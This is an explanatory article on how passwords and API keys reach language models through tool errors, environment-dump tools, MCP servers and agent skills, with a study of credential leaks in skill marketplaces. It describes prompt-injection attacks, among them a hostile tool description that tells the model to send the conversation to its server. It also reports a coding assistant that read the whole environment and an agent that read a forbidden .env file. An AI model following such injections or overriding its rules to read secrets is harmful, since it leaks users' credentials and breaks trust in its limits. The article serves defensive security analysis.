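# Credential exposure when tools return environment variables or connection strings to a model

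## How a program's secrets reach a model

Credential exposure, in software built on language models, happens when a password, key or other secret enters a model's input. It has become a practical problem because models now use tools. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out actions the model requests, such as running a command or querying a database, and returns the results to the model before its next step. The tools need secrets to work, and sometimes their results include one. This can happen without an attack, for example when a database login fails and the error message contains the credentials.

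A secret, or credential, is a value that proves identity or grants access, such as a password. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to another company's service, so that the service can tell which account the request belongs to and what to allow. Most such secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common type, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The standard covers access tokens for OAuth, a system for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another, but API keys and database passwords usually work the same way.

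### Where programs keep their secrets

Source code is the easiest place to put a secret, but a bad one because people share it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 23,770,171 secrets in public code changes on the hosting site GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. The count comes from the detectors of GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, and does not show how many of the secrets still worked.

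The usual alternative to storing credentials in code is the environment variable, a named text value that a running program holds. The Twelve-Factor App's *Config*, part of a well-known set of rules for building web services, recommends environment variables for everything that differs between installations, including credentials. Its test is whether the owners could publish the whole codebase at any moment without compromising a credential. A codebase that keeps its credentials in environment variables passes, and developers are unlikely to publish the variables by accident along with the code.

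Environment variables also spread from one program to another. Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes each variable as having the form `name=value` and explains that a child process, meaning a program that another program starts, inherits a copy of its parent's environment by default. A developer who exports a database password in a terminal window so that one application will run therefore also passes it to every other program later started from that window, which may include a coding agent. Shell syntax can confine a variable to a single command, but exporting it once takes less typing. Because each child holds its own copy, deleting the variable from the parent does not remove it from programs already running.

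The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, builds on the same mechanism. A program that offers tools through the protocol is called an MCP server, and many of these servers run on the user's own computer as child processes of a chat or coding application. For these local servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) recommends retrieving credentials from the environment. The official client software limits which variables a server inherits. In the Python version, according to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, a local server receives a short list of variables that the developers consider safe, plus any that the operator has named for that server. The Model Context Protocol debugging guide shows how to name one, using an example with an API key stored in plain text in a configuration file. A database server started this way should therefore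 get the database password but not the user's cloud keys. An agent that runs shell commands directly has no such protection unless its makers built it in.

Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to securing MCP servers on the Azure cloud, lists environment variables, along with source code and logs, as places where people store credentials improperly. This conflicts less than it seems to with the Twelve-Factor rule of keeping secrets in the environment. The rule keeps secrets from leaking with source code, but it doesn't stop a running program from printing its own settings. When an agent started the program, a model reads that output.

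### A connection string, field by field

Databases add a complication, because programs often keep everything needed to open one in a single line of text, the connection string. Here is a made-up example for an online shop, stored in an environment variable:

`DATABASE_URL=postgresql://orders_app:maple-7731@db.shop.internal:5432/orders`

The layout follows PostgreSQL's *Database Connection Control Functions*, the manual page for connecting to that widely used database.

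| Field | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `postgresql` | Identifies the kind of database |
| User | `orders_app` | Names the account, and so the permissions |
| Password | `maple-7731` | Proves the right to use the account |
| Host | `db.shop.internal` | Gives the machine to contact |
| Port | `5432` | Picks out the database service on that machine |
| Database | `orders` | Selects one database among those on the server |

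Only the password in a connection string is strictly secret, but the other fields show where to use it. Someone who finds `maple-7731` alone in a log can't tell what it opens, whereas the whole string also identifies the account and the server. An outsider with the full string may still be unable to reach the server, since machines on a private network don't normally accept outside connections, but an agent running inside that network already has access to it.

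PostgreSQL connection strings can be hard to recognize. Every field after the scheme is optional, and if the password is missing, PostgreSQL's client library checks an environment variable for it. Symbols with a special meaning must be percent-encoded, so a password containing `@` appears with `%40` instead, and the same secret has two spellings. A second format lists settings, such as `host=localhost port=5432`, with no scheme at the front. The library marks the password as a field that a login window should hide, but that mark applies only to the separated fields and is lost when the whole string appears in an error message.

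### One turn of an agent's loop

Suppose an employee of the shop asks an agent how many orders came in yesterday. The application running the agent sends the model its context, which is all the text the model works from at that step: the question, some standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as `query_orders`, with yesterday's date, and it neither asks for a password nor needs one.

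The application passes the request to the MCP server that offers the tool. That server received the connection string in `DATABASE_URL` when it started. It parses the string and tries to connect, but the database is down for maintenance. The server's developer had found it useful to see which database a connection had failed to reach, so the error message reads "could not connect to" followed by the entire connection string.

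The protocol is designed to let the model see the resulting error. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), applications may show the model errors in the form of a request, and should show it failures that occur while a tool is running, so that it can correct itself and try again. An unreachable database is a failure of the second kind. This text is from the protocol's revision of July 28, 2026. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four of the leading developer kits supported the revision by the end of its first day.

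A credential can reach the model without the developer ever deciding to show it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the official TypeScript kit catches any exception (a program's internal signal that something went wrong) that a tool's code throws, and returns the exception's message as the text of the result. The message might come from a database library, written years before agents existed for a programmer looking at a private screen. If the message contains a password, the application adds it to the context with the rest of the result, and the model reads it at the next step.

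Successful calls can carry secrets too, for instance when a tool includes its own settings in a status report. The secret may then appear twice in one result, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a tool returning structured data repeat it as plain text for older software. When an agent runs a script, whatever the script prints becomes tool output, and forgotten debugging lines are a leading cause of exposure. A local MCP server uses its ordinary output channel for protocol messages, so developers send diagnostics to a separate error stream. In the Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, that stream goes by default to the error stream of the application that started the server. This keeps the diagnostics out of the model's context, although they may well end up in a log.

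The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" but gives no method for doing so. Server authors therefore have to send the model errors detailed enough to act on while removing anything that should not be there, even from messages that other people wrote.

After this one failed query, copies of the string may exist in nine places:

| Where the copy is | How it got there | Who can read it |
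|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The operator typed it in | Anyone with permission to read the file |
| Application's memory | The application read the file to start the server | The application |
| Server's environment | The application passed it on at launch | The server, and by default any program it starts |
| Server's memory | The server split the string to connect | The server |
| Error result | The error message quoted the string | The application |
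| Error stream or log | The server also reported the failure there | Anyone who reads the application's logs |
| Context | The application added the result | The model, at this step and later ones |
| Model provider's computers | The application sent the context to a hosted model | The provider |
| Saved transcript | The application stored the conversation | Anyone with permission to read that file |

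The tool needs the first four copies of the string to work, and one error message produced the rest. The provider also tends to receive the string more than once, because an application normally sends the conversation so far with each new step. A string that appears early in a long task is therefore sent many times.

Some credentials enter the context by design. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart or an open database transaction, returns a short identifier, which the model supplies on later calls. If the server does not check who is calling, the identifier is "necessarily a bearer token", according to MCP, which recommends making it hard to guess and limiting its lifetime. A leaked identifier could do more harm if it gives access to an open database transaction than to a shopping cart.

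### From exposure to onward disclosure

At this point in the example, the secret is exposed, meaning it is in the model's context. Onward disclosure happens when the secret passes from the context to a person, system or file that should not have it. Exposure does not always lead to disclosure, but disclosure can happen even if the model never repeats the secret, because other people and programs can read the same conversation.

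When a model quotes an error message that contains credentials, the harm depends partly on who the user is. Little is lost if the user is the employee who configured the database. But if the same agent answers a shop's customers, it may paste the whole message to a stranger while trying to explain why it cannot find an order. The company hosting the model also receives the text. How long the company keeps it depends on the provider's terms, and the person who looks after the database may not have chosen that provider.

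Secrets can also remain in files after a conversation ends. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 review by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the coding applications Cursor and Windsurf saved whole conversations in files that any user or program on the computer could read. The configuration file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, had the same permissions on a Mac. Malicious software running under an ordinary account could collect secrets from such files, and an automatic backup could copy them to cloud storage. One community-written server for the design service Figma exposed the user's access token twice, first by accepting it through the chat and then by writing it to a file that everyone on the machine could read. The applications may have changed their file permissions since the review.

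Secrets can also reach other connected tools, though this is less obvious. In principle, a tool receives only what the model sends it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, from the same month, demonstrates a way around this. Every MCP server supplies descriptions of its tools, which the application loads into the context as soon as it connects. The firm built a server whose description, posing as a compliance rule, directed the model to send that server the whole conversation, including other tools' output, once a common polite phrase appeared. The hostile server would then receive the shop's database password, even though it never had any connection to the database.

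An attacker could also set the trigger to text in the format of a cloud access key, which would make thefts rarer but the stolen data more valuable. Trail of Bits considers this a better option for a careful attacker than taking over the user's computer, which is easier to detect and may yield only an isolated machine with nothing on it. The demonstration requires the victim to install the malicious server first, and the firm gives no figures for how often models follow the description.

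That attack is a form of prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in material that a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the model receives instructions and reading material in the same form. OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking web security flaws, compares it with older attacks in which a program mistakes data for commands, with the model as the interpreter and ordinary text as the payload. The text can be in a tool's description, a customer's complaint or a web page. If the agent can send information out, for example by email, an attacker can use the planted text to request any password that appeared earlier in the conversation. Defenses help only partly. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tested ten of them and found none robust, and they conclude that no published defense fully prevents the attack.

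An agent that can run commands might also use the exposed password, without disclosing it, to get past an obstacle in its task.

### The five-stage chain

Kenney and colleagues, who work at Corvic AI, a company that makes a product for keeping credentials away from agents, and who test that product in the same paper, arrange these events into a chain of five stages:

1. Introduction: a reusable secret appears in a user's message, a source file, a tool definition or a server's configuration. For the shop, this is the configuration file.
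2. Propagation: the context, conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. Trigger: something prompts disclosure or misuse. It may be an injected instruction or a malicious tool response, but an ordinary mistake by the model will also do.
4. Execution: the credential authorizes an action, such as reading or deleting data or moving on to another system.
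5. Persistence: the credential goes on working away from the agent and the session in which it leaked.

The chain fits best when a user pastes a key straight into a chat, which is the case the paper illustrates. The first two stages fit tool output less well. The string belonged in the configuration file and was exposed only at propagation, when the error message carried it into the context. Some leaks also skip stages or follow a different order. A colleague can read a secret in an readable transcript without any trigger, and the issuer sets a credential's lifetime well before any leak. Persistence still deserves its own stage, since earlier research on public code repositories, cited in the paper, found that many secrets remained valid long after their owners had published them.

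According to Kenney and colleagues, keeping reusable secrets out of both the text that the model can see and the running environment that the agent can inspect prevents most of the copying in the second stage. The last two stages can still occur, they say, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that it has permission to perform.

MCP01, the first entry in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for MCP systems, covers token mismanagement and secret exposure. It includes hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in protocol logs. OWASP warns that attackers may retrieve these secrets through prompt injection, compromised context or debug traces. In late November 2026, the list was still in beta release and pilot testing, the third of five phases. Microsoft's Azure guide, which follows the list entry by entry,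 adds the term "contextual secret leakage" for secrets that pass through a tool call and remain where later prompts can reach them. Either an attacker or an innocent user could then retrieve them. Neither organization reports how often these exposures happen.

### What the credential can do

The harm a leaked connection string can do depends on the account behind it. Least privilege is the principle that a credential should grant only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Kenney and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. If `orders_app` can only read one table and its password expires tonight, whoever holds the string can read only that table, and only until the password expires. If the string belongs to the administrator's account, they can read the customer records and delete them.

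Agents often have more access than anyone meant to give them because of ambient authority, which is the access a program has simply because of where it runs. For example, the program may inherit environment variables or use an account that the computer is already logged in to. Nobody grants this access for a particular request, and the program does not have to specify which permission it is using or on whose behalf.

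Ambient authority makes it easier to create a confused deputy, Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program with legitimate power that someone without that power tricks into acting for them. Suppose a customer with no access to the shop's database writes a complaint containing instructions to cancel every open order. An agent reads the complaint, mistakes the instructions for part of its job, and cancels the orders through its own database tool. The customer hasn't learned the database password, and the attack would work just as well if the model had never seen it.

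## A tool that prints the whole environment

In the shop example, a password reached the model because a developer had put too much into an error message. A tool can also return passwords as its normal result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project publishes a test server called "everything", which developers of MCP applications use to try out each feature of the protocol. One of its tools returns every environment variable that the server holds, including any passwords.

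### The everything server

The tool was first called `printEnv` and later `get-env`. Glama's *Everything MCP Server*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, documents it under the earlier name. The tool takes no inputs and returns all the environment variables as JSON to help debug the server's configuration. It does this with a single expression, `JSON.stringify(process.env, null, 2)`. This takes the JavaScript program's environment, stored in `process.env`, and converts it to indented text without checking the values.

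Developers need a way to check which environment variables reach an MCP server, because the application that starts the server decides which to pass on, and a server that is missing one may fail in a confusing way. Glama's *mcp-echo-env* describes a small server built for this check. The developer starts it from a project folder with a test variable, `WORKSPACE_SLUG=demo`, then has the application call the tool and compares the reported folder and value with the real ones. A mismatch means the application is not passing the environment along. The test needs only these two harmless values, whereas `get-env` returns the whole environment.

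A scan of the Model Context Protocol server on March 28, 2026 recorded what an application learns about `get-env` when it connects. The tool's description reads "Returns all environment variables, helpful for debugging MCP server configuration", which will make it seem suitable to a model trying to fix a misbehaving server. The description doesn't mention secrets, and the tool lists no inputs that would let the model request only some of the variables.

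How much the tool exposes depends on how the server was started. The suggested setup for Claude Desktop specifies no extra variables for the server, so if the application passes only those on the official client's short safe list, the tool may return only harmless values such as the home folder and search path. But the documentation also gives commands for starting the server by hand. A server started that way inherits every variable exported in that terminal window, which could include cloud keys or the shop's `DATABASE_URL`.

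Model Context Protocol's README for its reference servers describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and leaves developers to add safeguards that suit their own situation. The everything server's documentation states that it "is not intended to be a useful server", but also has one-click buttons for installing it in VS Code, a code editor. The page *@modelcontextprotocol/server-everything* on ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, showed 125,222 downloads in one month in spring 2026. Automated tests and repeat installations inflate such counts, and many of the remaining users are presumably the client builders the server is meant for.

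### Copies in other servers

Developers learn from reference code by copying it, sometimes without the warning. The third-party MCP Elicitations Demo Server has a tool with the same name and line of code, according to Glama's *printEnv*. *MCP Everything* describes a standalone project whose developers extracted it from the official server and now maintain it in two programming languages. Glama also lists a third-party "everything-server" that offers the tool for debugging.

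MCP Action Firewall, a server whose name suggests security, appears in the directory with `get-env` and its original description. Glama's *Print Environment Tool* includes a quality review that gives this description four out of five for disclosing the tool's behavior. The reviewer notes that the description omits potential security concerns but considers it sufficient for a debugging tool.

Other developers have independently built tools with the same design. Glama's *Get WSL environment variables* describes a tool for Linux running inside Windows that runs `env` and returns every variable unless the caller supplies a filter. The directory labels the tool read-only, which is accurate because it changes nothing on the computer. But the label doesn't mean the tool is safe, since reading a secret is enough to expose it.

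A server adapted from the everything server can be more dangerous than the original. Suppose the shop's developer uses the everything server as a template, adds `query_orders` and forgets to delete `get-env`. The operator has to give this server the connection string so that it can query the database. The client's short list of safe variables doesn't protect the string, because the operator has added `DATABASE_URL` to it. Any model connected to the server can get the database password by calling `get-env` once, with no inputs. None of the directory entries records a real leak of this kind.

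### Change 4001

In change 4001, a 2026 proposal to the Model Context Protocol repository, a contributor treats the full dump as a security issue. The rewritten `get-env` requires the name of one variable, in an input called `key`, and returns only that variable's value. If the variable does not exist, the tool returns a message that the variable is not set. The contributor also had to rewrite the automated tests. One of them had checked that the tool returned all environment variables, so the old behavior was deliberate.

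The proposal was still open in late April 2026. In May, the project's feature list, *Everything Server*, still described `get-env` as returning all variables, but that is weak evidence about the code because change 4001 doesn't edit the feature list. The package has since had at least one new version, which *Model Context Protocol Servers Repository Releases Version 2026.8.31* describes as a routine automated update without a detailed changelog. Anyone who runs the server can tell which version of the tool they have by checking whether `get-env` asks for a `key`.

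Requiring the model to name one variable prevents a common kind of accident. A model that wants to know whether the shop's software is running in test mode needs only `NODE_ENV`, but the original tool also gives it the database password. The new tool returns a single word. It also helps users whose application asks them to approve each tool call. They can see that the model is requesting `DATABASE_URL` and refuse, whereas every request to the original tool looks the same.

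The new code still accepts any name, however, so it does little against a deliberate request. An attacker who plants instructions in a customer complaint can tell the agent to look up `DATABASE_URL`, a conventional name that is easy to guess. If the guess is wrong, the tool reports that the variable is not set, and the agent can try another. An agent may also make the same request without an attacker's involvement, because the connection string is the obvious thing to inspect when the database connection keeps failing. To stop both, the server would need a fixed list of variables it is allowed to return, and change 4001 does not add one.

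### One environment through five tools

Other developers have tried to make environment tools safer by hiding part of what they return. Suppose the shop's server holds these five variables, all invented:

- `NODE_ENV=production`
- `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT=uk`
- `DATABASE_URL=postgresql://orders_app:maple-7731@db.shop.internal:5432/orders`
- `PAYMENTS_API_KEY=pay_6c41f09be2`
- `REFUND_PASSWORD=4821`

The first two are harmless, and the last is a code that staff enter to approve a refund. The table shows what a model would receive from each of five designs.

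| Variable | Full dump | One named value | First five characters | Masking by name | Set or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NODE_ENV` | `production` | `production`, if requested | `produ***` | `production` | Set |
| `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` | `uk` | `uk`, if requested | `uk***` | `***` | Set |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Whole string | Whole string, if requested | `postg***` | Whole string | Set |
| `PAYMENTS_API_KEY` | `pay_6c41f09be2` | `pay_6c41f09be2`, if requested | `pay_6***` | `***` | Set |
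| `REFUND_PASSWORD` | `4821` | `4821`, if requested | `4821***` | `***` | Set |

The first-characters design comes from a demonstration server called Dangerous MCP. Its code, in Glama's *get_environment_variables*, prints the name of every environment variable with the first five characters of its value and three asterisks. This hides long values tolerably well. The start of the connection string shows only that the database is PostgreSQL, and the start of an API key is often a fixed prefix that identifies the issuer. The refund code has only four characters, so the tool prints all of it. Anyone who knows the format can also tell that the code is complete, because the tool would have shown a fifth character if there were one. The model also learns the name of every variable, which helps it decide what else to ask for.

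Glama's *mcp is dangerous* explains that Dangerous MCP began when its author noticed how much access tools have to a user's machine, including its files and environment variables. The author did not offer the shortening of values as a protection, and the server's code reads each value in full before shortening it. A malicious server could send the full values to its owner and show the model nothing, so hiding values from the model gives no protection against whoever wrote the server.

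Masking by name is more selective. The server described in *Environment Tool* returns three asterisks in place of any value whose variable name contains a word such as PASSWORD, SECRET, TOKEN, KEY, CREDENTIAL or PRIVATE. In the shop's environment, matching on those six words hides the refund code and the payments key. It also hides the keyboard layout, because "KEYBOARD" contains "KEY", but this does the shop little harm. The model still receives the full connection string, including its password, because the name `DATABASE_URL` contains none of the six words.

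That server may do better than this, because its list also covers "similar patterns" and operators can add their own names. Someone still has to think of each name in advance. Adding "URL" would catch the connection string, but it would also hide every ordinary web address in the settings, and an operator who needs those addresses for debugging may remove it. A variable's name is not a reliable guide to its value, so a filter has to check the value itself to find a password in a variable whose name doesn't suggest one.

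The variable's owner or the caller may also decide what to mask. The tool in Glama's *get-env-var* hides a value if its owner has marked the variable as sensitive, so `DATABASE_URL` is protected only if the owner remembers to mark it. According to a review in Glama's *get env*, another tool's description doesn't explain when masking is appropriate, which suggests that the caller decides. If the caller is a model, planted text could lead it to request unmasked values. In the *Environment Tool* design, the server masks values whatever the model requests, which is clearly better.

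The last design, a `has` action that *Environment Tool* also describes, takes a variable's name and reports only whether that variable exists. This is enough to diagnose a common fault, a variable that the application never passed on, and no request can make the action reveal the password. It can't show that the connection string has the wrong host. For that, a developer could write a tool that splits the string and returns the host and port without the password, though each kind of setting would need a little extra code.

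These restrictions apply only to calls that go through the tool. An agent that can run shell commands can use `env` to print every variable, including any the tool would have hidden.

### A missing configuration file

An agent may read the whole environment without prompting from an attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology news site TechRadar, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read all of the computer's environment variables instead, and live passwords leaked. This is quite a sensible way to look for a missing setting, and a human programmer might well do the same, but whatever the assistant reads usually also goes to a model provider.

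The article's page title gives a broader version, in which the assistant admits to leaking production passwords and human-resources tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Configuration files differ from environment variables, so the title may describe a second habit of the same assistant rather than the first. Udinmwen attributes the problem to agents' lack of institutional memory. An agent normally starts each session with a fresh context, so a warning given in one session has no effect on the next unless the application saves it.

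The evidence for the leak is weaker than the headline suggests. It comes from the assistant's "confession", and a model generates an account of its past actions afterwards. The account may be accurate if the commands and their results are still in the context. If they are not, or if the question already assumes guilt, the model can produce a convincing confession to something that never happened. A saved log of the commands and their output would settle whether the leak happened. "Leaked" could mean that the passwords went no further than the model's provider, or that somebody outside the company obtained them, which would be much worse.

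TechRadar tags the article with NordLayer AI Scout, a product of the business security company NordLayer. The tag suggests that the story came from NordLayer, which benefits when businesses worry about what their AI agents are doing. The basic sequence is still easy to believe, since it takes only one standard command, but the number of sessions and the seriousness of the damage are harder to accept on the assistant's account alone.

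Many developers keep the variables for their own machine in a file named `.env`, which they load just before starting the application. eve.gd's blog post *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a smaller case from April 2026, in which a colleague used Anthropic's model Claude through the coding application Cursor. The colleague's AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, specifically told Claude not to read the `.env` file, but Claude read it anyway. This is one person's secondhand account, not a vendor's report, and it doesn't show how often models ignore such instructions. It does show why a written rule is a weak safeguard for a secret, because the rule was only text for the model to read and the application could still open the file.

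## Agent skills that print credentials

A tool such as `get-env` returns secrets by design, but an agent skill, an add-on that teaches an agent to do a particular task, can expose them by accident when one of its scripts prints a password or token. Researchers have counted how often this happens in two large collections of skills, and the rate in one was about seven times the rate in the other.

### What a skill contains

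Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that must contain a file named `SKILL.md`, with a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. It may also contain a `scripts` folder of programs for the agent to run. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that a user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills, and that the skill can then use the shell, files, network access and credentials that the agent already has. This is ambient authority again, since nobody decides which credentials a particular skill may use.

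Suppose the shop installs a skill for weekly sales reports. At startup the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When an employee asks for a report, the agent reads `SKILL.md` and runs `scripts/report.py` as instructed there. The script takes `DATABASE_URL` from the environment, queries the database and prints the totals. The application adds the printed text to the context because the model needs the totals to write the report. If the script's author added a line to print the connection string while checking the settings and forgot to delete it, the password goes into the context with the totals.

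According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude runs a skill's script, only the script's output enters the context, not its code. This saves space, but it means that the model usually can't detect a line that prints a password until the password is already in its context.

Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* says that the agent reads a script's error stream as well as its ordinary output. Sending diagnostics to the error stream therefore doesn't keep them out of the context, as it does with a local MCP server. The guide also warns that a script cannot stop to ask for a password, and tells authors to accept input through command-line flags, environment variables or standard input. A flag is a bad place for a secret because the model writes the command, so the secret must already be in its context. The guide gives no advice on keeping secrets out of the output.

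### From 17,022 skills to 520

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large study of the problem, *Credential Leakage in LLM Agent Skills*. On February 12, 2026, SkillsMP, a marketplace for open-source skills, had 170,226 skills. The team randomly sampled a tenth of them (17,022) because they wanted to run suspicious skills under close monitoring and could not do that for the whole marketplace.

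The team first searched for words and patterns associated with credentials, such as the prefixes of common API keys or the `postgres://` at the start of a connection string. This eliminated 8,343 skills. In the written instructions of the rest, the team kept a match if a credential word appeared close to a verb such as "send" or "log", or if the text resembled a prompt injection or an attempt to trick the user into revealing a secret. For code, it used syntax trees, which represent a program's structure, and kept a match if the program passed the credential to a function that prints, writes to a file or sends data over the network. These filters left 3,156 candidates.

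The team then ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on its default settings. The team supplied fake credentials in realistic formats through environment variables, configuration files and any login parameters the skill documented. Each fake carried a marker unique to that skill, so the team could recognize it in printed text, files or network traffic. The team ran each skill six times. Three runs used an ordinary request based on the skill's description. In the other three, the team planted an instruction in material the skill would normally read, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key.

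A skill went on to the next stage if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the three normal runs, or in at least one of the three attacked runs. The rule for normal runs was stricter to remove one-off results, because agents behave differently from run to run. The team reasoned that a single successful attack proves a weakness. These rules left 1,427 skills.

Signs of a leak were not enough to convict a skill, since one that sends a weather service its own key is working properly. Three of the researchers therefore compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. The results depended heavily on which runs had raised the alarm:

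| Normal runs with a leak | Attacked runs with a leak | Skills | Harmless | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 or more | 237 | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 or more | 91 | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 1,099 | 907 | 181 | 11 |

The review confirmed 520 skills (3.1% of the sample), of which 437 were careless and 83 malicious. Sampling error could shift that percentage by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way, but the filters matter more. The team never ran the 13,866 skills they filtered out, and the code filter did not follow a secret from one variable into another. Each run was also limited to two minutes. If anything, these limitations make the count too low.

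### What the careless skills did

The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues, and 1,371 of these were in the careless skills. Chen and colleagues sort those into four patterns:

| Pattern | What it includes | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Console logs, debug output, API responses | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Secrets written into code, documentation or settings | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
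| Insecure storage | Secrets passed in command arguments or web addresses | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row. The paper's summary overstates the role of print statements by attributing the whole 73.5% to them, since the category also includes API responses. The percentage also covers only the careless skills' issues, and would be 59% of all 1,708 issues. A separate count by skill is more useful here, and it lists printed output as a channel for 394 of the 520 affected skills (75.8%).

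Of the 107 skills with hardcoded credentials, 72% had signs of AI assistance in the notes that developers attach to code changes. The researchers suggest that coding assistants are spreading bad habits, but they give no comparable figure for skills without leaks, which may have had just as much help from AI. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts 34 skills with hardcoded secrets on ClawHub, a rival marketplace to SkillsMP.

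In 16 of the 520 skills, the written instructions were enough to leak credentials without any code. Snyk, a company that sells security software, describes an email skill whose instructions lead the model to output an inbox address containing the user's key. If the user later asks what the agent has been doing, the answer will probably include the key.

The malicious skills had 337 issues in six further patterns. Just over half (176) were remote exploitation, such as backdoors that let an attacker run commands on the user's machine, and 116 were attempts to disguise code. The rest were credential theft, data exfiltration, hijacking the computer's resources, and methods of staying installed. One skill, `weather-data-fetcher`, advertised forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker. This kind of theft can happen without the model seeing the secret, so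 cleaning up the printed output would not stop it.

### Two tokens on the console

The paper's example of a printed secret is a skill called `google-workspace`. One line of its code uses `console.log`, JavaScript's ordinary print command, to print the two OAuth tokens that the skill holds for the user's account. With invented values, the output looks like this:

```json
{"tokens": {"access_token": "made-up-access-4f7c", "refresh_token": "made-up-refresh-93be"}}
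```

The access token is a bearer credential that usually expires within hours, and the refresh token is used to obtain new ones. A thief can use the access token alone, but may also need the application's own credentials to use the refresh token. The skill's directory page on skills.sh, *google-workspace*, lists Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Docs and Sheets among the services the skill covers. The tokens' access to these services depends on the permissions the user approved.

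Printing a token is a normal way to check that a login worked. Tessl's *google workspace*, another directory page, shows that the skill has its own login command. When an agent runs a command that prints tokens, they stay in its context instead of scrolling away as they would in a developer's terminal. The agent then goes on to read emails and web pages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. An attacker may only need to send the user an email to get the tokens, whereas stealing a secret from an ordinary log file requires access to the file first.

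Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in their sandbox with planted text. They also point out that someone could simply ask the agent to show the tokens, which matters if people other than the account's owner use the agent.

### What the headline figures mean

The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) are exploitable "during normal execution", but its own table of runs doesn't show that almost all of them leak without an attacker. Only 283 leaked in two or more of the normal runs. To reach 466, at least 183 of the remaining 237 would have to have leaked in exactly one normal run, yet the paper describes that group as behaving normally until attacked. The 466 figure probably counts skills that leaked at runtime either normally or under attack. According to the paper, the other 54 had secrets in their published files but did not leak at runtime, which is odd because a skill had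 to show signs of a runtime leak to reach the reviewers.

In the sandbox, "exploitable" meant only that a fake credential appeared where it should not have; no test used one to enter an account. The 89.6% is a share of skills, but Wake Forest University's *AI agents are all the rage*, a news item from a co-author's employer, reports it as a share of leaked credentials.

It is also unclear whether the 237 skills that failed only under attack were at fault. The fake keys were in the container's environment, and Claude Code can run `env` without any skill. The paper describes no control in which the agent read the same planted text with the skill removed, so the agent may be at fault for some of these leaks.

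For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues planted commands in material for 200 ClawHub skills that a scan had flagged for possible coding flaws. The agent ran the command in 97 cases, but the researchers checked the code and found no real flaw in 56 of those 97 skills. The agent's own shell had usually run the command before the skill started. When the researchers gave the agent a tool that starts programs without a shell, only 10 of the 97 skills still ran the planted command. The experiment tested running code, not printing keys, and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but it is still a good reason not to blame the skill for every successful attack.

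Chen and colleagues also report that 76.3% of cases (397) can be found only by analyzing the instructions and the code together. This is hard to reconcile with their filter. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates triggered both the text check and the code check, so at least 286 of the 397 entered the study after triggering only one. The instructions do affect how an agent calls a script, and so whether a leak happens. But a scanner that looks only at code would have flagged most of these skills as suspicious.

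Testing one marketplace with one agent program is enough to show how credentials reach the model, because any agent that follows the skills guide reads what scripts print. The rates may differ in other applications, which might remove secrets from the output or use a model that is better at ignoring planted instructions. SkillsMP had also grown to more than 1.6 million skills by the time of the Wake Forest article, over nine times as many as in February.

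The 3.1% figure is a share of skills rather than of use, so a skill that nobody has installed counts the same as one that thousands of people run every day. It also covers many skills that have nothing to do with credentials. Among the 8,679 skills that passed the first keyword search, 6% were affected, which is probably a better guide for someone about to connect a skill to an account.

The 381 skills in which Li and colleagues confirmed at least one flaw had 529,181 downloads in total. Their median was 1,154, compared with 1,041 for all of ClawHub, so flawed skills are unlikely to be mostly ones that nobody wants. These figures don't show how many people use skills that print credentials, because automatic copying inflates download counts and only 22 of the 381 had a confirmed printed secret.

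### Fixes and surviving copies

The researchers reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, whose maintainers began to act within 48 hours. The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded credential cases, or 98 of the 107 skills. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that all 107 repositories removed their secrets, which contradicts the 91.6% figure. They give no repair rate for information exposure, by far the largest category. Wake Forest University claims that developers fixed most of the careless flaws, but these figures don't establish that.

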